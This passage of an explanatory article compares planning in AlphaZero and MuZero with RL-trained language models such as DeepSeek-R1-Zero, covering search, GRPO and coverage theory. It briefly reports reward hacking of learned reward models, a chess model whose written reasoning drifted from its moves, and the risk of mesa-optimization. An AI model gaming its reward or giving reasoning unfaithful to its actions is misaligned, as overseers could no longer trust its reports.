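# Planning in agents trained from scratch and in language models trained further by reinforcement learning

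## The two training routes and what counts as planning

In artificial intelligence, planning means forming possible sequences of actions, predicting their consequences, and letting an evaluation of those consequences influence which action to take. Programmers have long written planners by hand, such as the search routine of a classical chess engine. An agent can also learn to plan through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it receives numerical rewards for its actions and a training algorithm adjusts its neural network to make well-rewarded actions more probable.

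Researchers have taken two routes to such an agent. In the first, a network starts from random weights and learns by RL without human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known from-scratch agent. It trained by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. In the second, developers pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol) in a large body of mostly human text, then train it further with RL. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were trained this way.

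An agent trained from scratch knows nothing about its task when reinforcement learning begins, whereas a pretrained language model may already know a good deal about it. The language model may also have picked up human habits and aims.

### One puzzle, two agents

A chess puzzle illustrates the difference. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows a position in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move gives away a piece, so it looks bad to anyone who doesn't calculate further.

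Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, has a network with two outputs for such a position. Its policy assigns a probability to every legal move. Its value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In self-play the reward is the result of the game, and one game from first move to last is an episode. After enough episodes the policy should put most of its probability on knight to g6, and the value should favour White in spite of the lost knight. (The particular Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined is one step removed from this. Its developers trained it to reproduce the output of searches by an earlier model, which the researchers regard as a similar objective.)

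For the other route, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built small chess-only language models and trained them in the same stages as large language models. The models write in chess moves, not English. Their vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move takes four: the piece, its starting square, its destination square, and a flag for events such as check or castling. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess, drawn from a corpus of 54 billion tokens. A model at this stage plays what a human would plausibly play, which on the g6 puzzle could easily be a move other than g6.

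The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples in the format the developers want. Each example listed several possible continuations of a puzzle and ended with the best one, which a verifier such as the chess engine Stockfish had selected.

Then came RL, on about 62,000 puzzles. An episode is now one attempt at one puzzle. If the model's move matches the solution, the environment plays the opponent's reply; if it does not, the episode ends on the spot. The reward is 1 for a complete correct line and 0 for anything less, so a model that found the knight sacrifice and then missed the rook mate would earn nothing. Because a program checks the answer and no person has to, researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. The training objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Roughly, training maximises

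expected reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence is zero if the two policies give identical probabilities and grows as they separate. Shen and colleagues set β to 0.001, a light penalty. Some researchers drop it: Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, did without it when they trained a 7-billion-parameter text model on chess. A penalty of this sort would be pointless for a network whose starting policy was random.

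Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone, without human games, impractical for language models so far, because the space of possible outputs is enormous and a random policy almost never earns a reward. Even with their small vocabulary of 81 tokens, four tokens drawn at random can form about 43 million sequences, only one of which spells the winning knight move. Leela's network has far fewer options, at most a few dozen in a typical position, because its output layer rules out illegal moves. Sparse rewards are a problem because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones against the worse, so it has no difference to reinforce when all eight earn zero.

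### Three conditions for planning

Suppose that both agents now play knight to g6. The move alone doesn't show that either agent planned it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) sets three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans (sequences of potential future actions), it must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. In the puzzle, the agent must represent the line "knight g6, pawn takes, rook h4" in some form and predict that it ends in mate. If an experimenter altered the stored line, the agent's move should change.

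An agent that has only learned that sacrifices near the enemy king tend to work does not meet the first condition, however often it is right. The last condition excludes an agent that produces a plausible plan after its move is settled.

The predictions do not have to be correct for a trace to count as planning. Shen and colleagues print a sample trace from one of their models that arrives at the right answer, queen takes f7 with checkmate. Before that, the trace lists a line in which White's knight first moves to h3, the queen then takes f7, marked as checkmate, and Black captures the queen. This is a plain error, since no move can follow a checkmate, but the trace still forms lines and ends by picking one, as planning requires.

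RL researchers used to require more than these three conditions. By the usual definition, an agent plans only if it uses an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Agents with such a component are called model-based. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game as its model, while its successor MuZero learns a model, and both run a hand-written search over it. A model-free agent has no such component and uses a general-purpose network to go from observation to action. Bush and colleagues wanted to investigate whether a model-free agent could learn to plan, so they loosened the definition, which had ruled that out in advance. They studied a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and concluded that it does plan. "Model-free" therefore describes only how engineers designed the agent, whatever its weights learn in training. A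 language model has no separate world-model component either, but in learning to predict text it may have learned a lot about what tends to follow from a given action or event.

The conditions cover only planning that happens when the agent is choosing an action. They exclude what RL researchers call background planning, in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy and later acts on that policy directly.

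Look-ahead also differs from search. Look-ahead means using represented future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line, while search means comparing several lines. An agent that follows a knight sacrifice through to mate and then plays it has looked ahead. If it also follows a quiet knight retreat, and prefers the sacrifice because the retreat leads nowhere, it has searched. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for Leela's network and state that they did not test whether it compares lines. Cruz (2025) tested for this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports evidence that the same engine's policy network does consider multiple lines. The distinction matters because a planner that follows only one line depends on its first idea being good, and it cannot count on that in an unfamiliar setting.

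### Where the planning happens

Planning can take place in an external search program, inside one pass of the network, or in written reasoning.

When AlphaZero plays, it uses an external program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), to grow a tree of possible continuations. The program repeatedly calls the network, using the policy to decide which moves to try and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. This combined system would plan even if the network had learned only rules of thumb.

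Without the search program, the network has one pass to turn a position into a move. Any look-ahead has to happen in the activations, the numbers that the layers compute between input and output. Leela's network plays this way at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Some networks, including the Sokoban agent, repeat their internal computation a few times before each action, and planning in those repetitions also counts as internal.

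A language model can instead write out candidate plans as tokens before it answers. Each token requires another forward pass, and each pass takes in the text written so far, so that text serves as working memory.

A single model can serve as world model, value function and policy. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on chess and three other board games, using values and best moves from game engines as targets. The model predicts the position that follows a move, lists the legal moves, rates them and names the best. Combined with MCTS, it reached what the researchers describe as grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero. They also trained the model to write out a search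 tree itself. In one example position, the model rated a move to d6 highest without searching, but its written search found the only winning move, a capture on g6. Schultz and colleagues call this second method "internal" search, by which they mean search in text that the model writes, not look-ahead inside a single forward pass.

A correct answer to a puzzle is consistent with all of these, and also with no planning at all. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to play knight forks, attacks on two pieces at once, purely from what they look like on the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites a result that networks can do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Even strong moves don't show on their own whether a network looked ahead. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at an estimated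 rating of about 1700 by writing down the next move with no reasoning, and that a DeepMind transformer with 270 million parameters and no search program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess.

Written reasoning can be misleading evidence of planning, even though anyone can read it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their chess-playing text model to name the best move immediately and another to write out a strong line of four to six moves with an evaluation at the end. After RL, the two scored about equally well. The version trained on whole lines mostly gave reasoning that agreed with its moves, while the other kept improving at chess as its written reasoning became inconsistent with the moves it chose. Another language model judged the agreement, so the measurement is rough, but the inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that the written reasoning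 produced the moves.

### What a general planner would be, and what pretraining might add

None of the chess systems above is a general planner, meaning an agent that plans competently for new goals in environments absent from its training. To qualify, a chess agent would have to plan well when told to lose as fast as possible, and when given a game whose rules are new to it. Schultz and colleagues' model plays four games, but it trained on all four. AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, but each trained network plays only the game it trained on. Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

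Pretraining might help in three ways. It might supply a world model, which one can test before any RL by giving the predictor a state and an action and comparing the state it predicts with the real one. It might supply a good prior, meaning starting probabilities that already favour sensible actions. To test this, one can sample k answers per problem from the predictor before RL and record the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@k). Or it might improve sample efficiency, which one can test by running identical RL on two networks that differ only in pretraining and counting the episodes each needs to reach a given score. Pretraining can provide one of these benefits without another. For example, Shen and colleagues pretrained on games by players rated from 800 to 3000, and a model could learn from such games exactly how the pieces move while still favouring a weak player's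 choices.

Which route produces planning inside the network also matters to people who worry about the goals of AI systems. With an external search, a programmer wrote the procedure and specified what counts as winning. A planner that forms inside the network scores its plans by a standard that nobody wrote down. Training produced that standard, and it may differ from the reward. Jenner and colleagues call this possibility mesa-optimization and mention it as a potential source of new risks.

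Each kind of evidence answers only part of these questions. Training records show what performance a route reached and how many episodes it took, but not what the network computes. Theory shows what follows from its assumptions, which real training runs may violate. Experiments that remove or vary the human data can isolate its effect, but usually in models far smaller than those in use; the largest model in Shen and colleagues' experiments has 1 billion parameters. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations, shows that the information is present, but to establish that the agent uses it, researchers must intervene on the activations. Tests on unfamiliar tasks measure how far an agent's competence extends without identifying the mechanism behind it.

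## How AlphaZero, MuZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained

DeepMind described AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. Both are old by the standards of AI, but they still show how far RL can get starting from random weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. It is also older than the models people now use, but DeepSeek published the details of its training, down to the number of answers sampled per question.

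AlphaZero grew out of the Go program AlphaGo. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, and that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced them with self-play. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

### AlphaZero's training loop

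Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of each game and no advice on how to play it. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The vector p holds a probability for every move, and v estimates the result of the game, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. For chess, the input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which record where the pieces stood in the last eight positions and a few facts such as castling rights. The vector p covers 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. AlphaZero started with random weights, which made both outputs noise, so it played its first games at random.

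Before every move in a training game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions that the search has explored so far, taking at each position the move with the highest score. Silver and colleagues describe the score in words: it favours moves with few visits, a high probability and a high value. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the MuZero paper, print the formula and reuse AlphaZero's constants for board games:

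score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) × C

C = 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have passed through move a. P(s, a) is the move's prior, the probability the network gave it. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The change in C hardly matters at this scale, since it rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

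When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and calls the network once. The network's p supplies the priors for the moves from that position, and the program uses v to update the average Q of each move on the path that led there. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the real result instead of v.

The knight sacrifice on g6 from the previous section illustrates the formula. Suppose there are only two candidate moves, a quiet retreat with a prior of 0.95 and the sacrifice with a prior of 0.05. Suppose also that the retreat leads to even positions, worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an untried move starts with a Q of 0. After 50 simulations, all of them on the retreat, the retreat scores about 0.66 and the sacrifice 0.44. The retreat's score then falls as its visit count grows, while the sacrifice's score rises with the total number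 of simulations. The sacrifice overtakes the retreat at about 0.62, just before the hundredth simulation, and the search tries it despite its low prior.

The first visits to the knight move may return low values, since White is a piece down. Eventually a simulation reaches the rook's move to h4, which counts as a win under the rules. The knight move's average value then rises, and almost all the remaining simulations choose it.

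After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root of the tree into a probability distribution, π. If 480 of the 800 simulations went to the knight move, π gives it a probability of 0.6. During training, the program picks its move at random in these proportions. It also adds noise to the priors at the root so that the search tries some unlikely moves. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

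When the game ends, every position in it has two training targets: the search's distribution π and the final result z. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the value output and the game's result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy output equals the search's distribution, so in the example it would push the knight move's probability from 0.05 towards 0.6. The third keeps the weights small. The next games use the updated network, and the loop repeats.

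For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, using 44 million self-play games. Shogi took 24 million games and Go 21 million. They used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. The chess run lasted nine hours, and after about four hours AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's, then the reigning computer champion. The fully trained program played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute per move and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

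### Why the search can teach the network

The policy target comes from a search that the same network guides. The network can learn from this target because the search uses more information than the network's initial output. That output is based on the current position alone, while the search adds hundreds of evaluations of positions that could follow, including some finished games, whose results the rules determine exactly. Training then teaches the network to approximate the result of 800 simulations in a single pass. The improved network gives the next search better priors and more reliable values at the ends of its lines.

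Early in training, the value output is useless, and the only information comes from the results of finished games. When a search happens to reach checkmate, it shows that the preceding position was won. Once the network has learned to evaluate such positions as won, a search can find the win without reaching checkmate. In this way, the network learns to evaluate positions progressively further from the end of the game.

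Two features of AlphaZero's method limit the effect of the network's errors. Silver and colleagues point out that MCTS averages the values in each branch, so many of the errors cancel, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search passes the largest error up to the root. AlphaZero also trains the network to predict the actual result of each game. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, AlphaZero will lose games with it, and training will lower the value.

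The search isn't guaranteed to improve on the network. If the right move has a tiny prior, 800 simulations may never try it, or may abandon it after one poor evaluation. But AlphaZero got stronger with more thinking time, and at a faster rate than Stockfish, so the search was helping in practice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives similar evidence from Leela Chess Zero. It examines puzzles that the network gets wrong and reports that the search-based training target would put almost all its weight on the solution.

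AlphaZero was trained on the results of a search that relied on a perfect simulator of the game. The search could use the simulator as often as needed to compute the exact position that would follow a move. Few problems outside board games have such a simulator.

### MuZero and its learned model

MuZero removes the simulator from the search and learns a substitute. Schrittwieser and colleagues split the network into three functions:

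s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns what the agent has seen, such as a Go board or the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f produces a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it moves from node to node by calling g instead of using the game's rules.

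To train the three functions together, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the real actions through g for five steps. At each step it compares three predictions with what was recorded:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

MuZero is trained to predict the reward received at each later step and the search's visit counts at that step, which are the target for its policy. In board games, the value target is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so their value target is the sum of the rewards over a limited number of steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

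This loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen, or to hold enough information to reconstruct the position. The model can drop any detail that never affects rewards, values or good moves. Earlier model-based agents had often tried to predict whole images, and in Atari they lagged behind model-free agents.

With this method, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. Training took a million steps, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

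Schrittwieser and colleagues also used MuZero to test how much a network benefits from being trained on the results of search. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, they kept the network size and amount of training fixed but replaced the search-based objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method that learns the value of each action. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They then varied the number of simulations per move during training and found that networks trained with more simulations improved faster. Even six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, although the search could not try all eight possible actions. This is only one game, but it's direct evidence that networks learn better when they are trained on the results of a better search.

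Search may matter less after training. In Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means it simply followed its policy output. The researchers suggest that the policy had by then learned from search how to choose good actions without it. If so, the search during training was a form of background planning.

In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules, even when the trained agent had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, extra simulations helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

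It is less clear how well the model would support plans that differ from the agent's usual behaviour. Training compares the model's predictions only with what followed the actions the agent took, so its predictions about other actions are extrapolations. The search rarely tests these extrapolations, because the prior steers it towards moves the agent already favours. MuZero does not rule out illegal moves inside the tree; it relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its games. The value output has the same limitation, since it estimates the outcome if the agent continues to act as usual. The Go result is some evidence that the model can support unusual plans, because very long searches must include unusual lines. The Atari plateau suggests the opposite, though it could also come from ordinary inaccuracy on familiar lines.

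A change of goal would probably be worse. MuZero's model predicts the rewards of the game it trained on, and training doesn't push the hidden state to keep facts that matter only for another goal. If a Ms. Pacman agent had to protect the ghosts instead, its model might lack the information it needed. This is an inference from the loss function, not an experimental result, but it suggests that this type of world model is a poor basis for a general planner.

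### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The researchers skipped the usual next step, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, and went straight to RL because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model explored.

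The training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program could check. A short template told the model to write out its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and left the content of the reasoning open. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a mathematics problem, the checker compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model received the format reward for using the tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit flaws in reward models during long training runs, known as reward hacking.

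The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, 16 in this case, and each answer i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The advantage measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward (leaving out the format reward) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer.

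The update then changes the weights to maximise the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

where ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and the clipping removes the incentive to raise it further once ρᵢ has passed 1 + ε. The weight β of the KL penalty was again 0.001. The researchers also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which means that the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to the pretrained starting point.

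An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a separate value network, usually about as large as the policy. This network requires extra memory and computation. Guo and colleagues explain that it also struggles with long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial answer is a poor guide to whether the full answer will be right. In their comparison on a mathematics task, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its default setting but came close after careful tuning.

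GRPO therefore has no equivalent of AlphaZero's search, which recommends a distribution over moves for every position. Instead, it scores a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, with one number that applies to every token. When a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Only averaging over many samples separates the useful steps from the rest.

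DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The average answer grew longer throughout training, and both score and length jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Nature published a version of the paper in 2025.

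DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, went through more stages. Its developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples in a readable, conversational style, then alternated RL with a further round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. It scored 79.8% on the same competition, so the extra stages improved its mathematics only slightly, but they greatly improved its ability to follow instructions and write readable answers.

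### What "Zero" means

The "Zero" in AlphaZero's name refers to the absence of human games in its training, which started from random weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went without human demonstrations only in the stage between pretraining and RL. Before RL began, it could already solve about one in six AIME problems. On training questions of similar difficulty, a group of 16 answers would contain two or three correct ones on average, so GRPO could reinforce them from the start.

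Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and enabled it to generate plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from other AI systems. Elsewhere, their paper describes R1-Zero as exploring reasoning "independent of human priors", which is hard to reconcile with this pretraining. The run does show that a pretrained model can improve its reasoning a great deal without being given worked solutions at the RL stage.

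The human data also visibly influenced R1-Zero's reasoning. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, which the researchers attribute to the base model's training text being mostly in those two languages. While working on an equation, one intermediate version stopped to write "Wait, wait" and announce an "aha moment". The model had learned such phrases from human writing, and RL made it use "wait" more often, presumably because rechecking led to more correct answers.

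### Larger reinforcement learning runs

A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential". A natural next step for developers is to use more computation for RL. Shen and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL in their small chess models. When the total is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak starting model achieves little. As the total grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for their model with 20 million parameters. If large language models follow the same pattern, developers with more computation should devote a larger fraction of it to RL, but R1 is far larger than these chess models, with 671 billion parameters.

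Guo and colleagues report that they used little large-scale RL on software engineering tasks because these take so long to evaluate, and that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at them. For writing and other tasks without a reliable checker, they had to use learned reward models. They used the learned preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last RL stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. They expect RL to surpass human ability wherever a verifier can evaluate the task, and call extending it to other tasks an open challenge. On this account, a larger RL run needs more tasks with reliable rewards as well as more chips.

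### Counting the experience

R1-Zero's RL run used 32 questions per step and generated 16 answers to each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, more than eight times as many episodes, to learn one game with fixed rules. On these figures alone, R1-Zero looks like by far the more efficient learner.

R1-Zero needed few trials because its base model had already learned so much from text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 2.8 million for every answer that R1-Zero generated during RL. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, the answers would have totaled about 211 billion tokens, 1.4% of the pretraining total.

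AlphaZero's figure of 44 million games also excludes the simulations it ran to choose each move. If we guess that a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, then 800 simulations per move add up to nearly 3 trillion. This was feasible because a chess program can apply the rules with very little computation. An agent that has to learn from a slow or expensive environment would get far fewer simulations.

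Agents trained from scratch can vary a lot in how much experience they need, as two versions of MuZero show. The standard version used 20 billion frames of an Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched its old games again with the newest network to get fresh training targets. It trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731% of the human testers' score, compared with 2,041% for the standard version. With a hundredth of the experience, the median score was almost two thirds lower but still well above human level.

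How much of R1-Zero's pretraining to count depends on the question. The total data needed to train a reasoning agent includes all 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Adding a skill to an existing base model requires only the RL run, and the same pretraining supports mathematics, programming and biology, whereas AlphaZero's chess games did not help train its Go network. The units also differ, since people wrote the text used in pretraining, while AlphaZero generated its games by playing them.

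| | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting weights** | Random | Random | DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| **Source of the training signal** | Visit counts from search; result of the game | Visit counts from search; rewards; result of the game or estimated return | A program that checks the final answer and the format |
| **Quantity of experience** | 44 million games (chess), 24 million (shogi), 21 million (Go) | 20 billion frames per Atari game; 1 million training steps of 2,048 positions in each board game | About 5.3 million sampled answers, after the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining |
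| **Where planning happens** | External tree search over the real rules | External tree search over a learned model | In the written reasoning, with no external search |

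## Theory of what a pretrained starting point gives reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn by RL because its base model already solved some of the problems. A policy learns nothing from attempts that all fail.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) derive in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward-dependent part of the GRPO update is zero when every answer in a group earns 0. A KL penalty can still move the weights, but only back towards the reference model.

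### How rare success gets

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions with 50 options each. Only one option is right each time, and the agent earns a reward only if it gets all 20 right. A uniform policy succeeds with probability 50⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴. Even with 5.3 million attempts, the number of answers R1-Zero generated, it would almost certainly never succeed.

A prior that is right 80% of the time at each decision succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%. The chance that a group of 16 samples contains at least one success is

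1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁶ ≈ 17%

so roughly one group in six gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

| Chance of the right option at each decision | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (uniform) | about 10⁻³⁴ | about 10⁻³³ |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 0.0015% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |

A small improvement in each decision greatly raises the chance of getting all 20 right, which is one reason RL can speed up once it starts making progress. Longer tasks are much harder. With 40 decisions, a prior that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. Most real tasks are easier than this example because they have more than one correct solution and let an agent notice and repair a mistake.

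### Why self-play escapes the problem

AlphaZero also started with a random policy, but it still learned because it played against itself. If it had trained only against Stockfish, it would have lost every game. Its value output would then have predicted a loss from every position, which would have given its search no basis for choosing one move over another.

In self-play the opponent is exactly as weak as the agent. Two random players blunder constantly, some of their games end in checkmate by accident, and each of those games has a winner as well as a loser. When the agent improves, its opponent improves with it, so wins and losses both stay common at every level of skill. If the agent wins half its games, the chance of losing 16 in a row is 1 in 65,536. The length of the game also matters less than in the 20-decision task, because a player doesn't need 40 perfect moves to win, only better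 ones than the opponent's. (Draws weaken the signal between strong players, but they don't remove it.)

This built-in curriculum requires a competitive game that an agent can play against itself. The difficulty of proving a theorem, solving a Sokoban level or fixing a software bug does not adjust to the agent's skill. Some single-player tasks make up for this with frequent rewards. In many Atari games, an agent pressing buttons at random scores a few points, so MuZero could start learning without an opponent.

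For other tasks, developers have to build the curriculum themselves. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the edge of a model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, ran RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by about 10 percentage points. But the teacher's solutions are demonstrations, so the method works by improving the prior and doesn't show how to train an agent from scratch.

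### Coverage

Theorists describe a useful prior in terms of coverage, the probability that a starting policy gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

C = max over prompts x and answers y of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. In the 20-decision task it is about 87 for the 80% prior and 10³⁴ for the uniform policy, if π\* almost always gives the right answer.

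Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many answers the algorithm draws from the model, and how many it sends to the checker for a reward. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of draws must be at least of the order of

min { C, exp(R/β) }

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. An algorithm can avoid this only by checking a sizeable fraction of all possible answers or by searching a space of policies that grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of checks, by contrast, need not depend on C at all. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the starting model and, in its first phase, checks only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already checked.

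In this theory, starting from a poor model wastes computation but not necessarily feedback. In practice it wastes both, because GRPO, as DeepSeek used it, checks every answer it samples. This is tolerable when a program can check an answer in milliseconds, but it would be much worse if each check required a laboratory experiment.

The theorem covers only policies with fixed features and a trainable final layer, and it assumes that the best policy is one of them. Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that fine-tuning stays close to this regime, but a long RL run that changes how a network represents problems would not stay close to it. The lower bound also comes from a constructed case with one hidden answer and few clues, while real problems usually contain hints.

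Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, obtain a similar result for a variant of the policy-gradient method, the family to which GRPO belongs. If the starting model gives the correct answer probability α, the number of reward checks needed to bring the error down to ε is roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. For prompts on which the starting model does no better than chance, 1/α becomes kᴺ, with k options at each of N steps. They also prove that no pretraining method can guarantee better than chance on such prompts without enough labelled examples to have nearly solved the task already.

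If a checker approves or rejects every step, the number of checks needed falls from kᴺ to about N × k. In the 20-decision task, that means 1,000 checks instead of 10³⁴. Foster and colleagues likewise prove that coverage per token can be exponentially better than coverage per answer, and that an algorithm can exploit this if it is allowed to return to a partial answer and continue from there. A step-by-step checker exists for chess puzzles, where an engine can check each move, but few programs can tell whether a half-finished proof is on the right track.

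Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a linear model and exactly one correct sequence of tokens per prompt, which is far stricter than a mathematics checker that reads only the final number. Their barrier also describes the worst case, in which practice on easy prompts does not help with hard ones. In real networks, such practice sometimes does help. Shen and colleagues found that RL brought out correct chess moves to which their models had given almost no probability. Still, the barrier reflects a real feature of training on a limited number of samples. *MInTRL* (2026) describes this as a truncated reward, because training behaves as if reward existed only for answers likely enough to appear in the sample.

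### Why predicting text produces coverage

Pretraining rewards a network for imitating text, and it isn't obvious that this should leave good answers within reach of sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that it does under certain conditions. They measure coverage by

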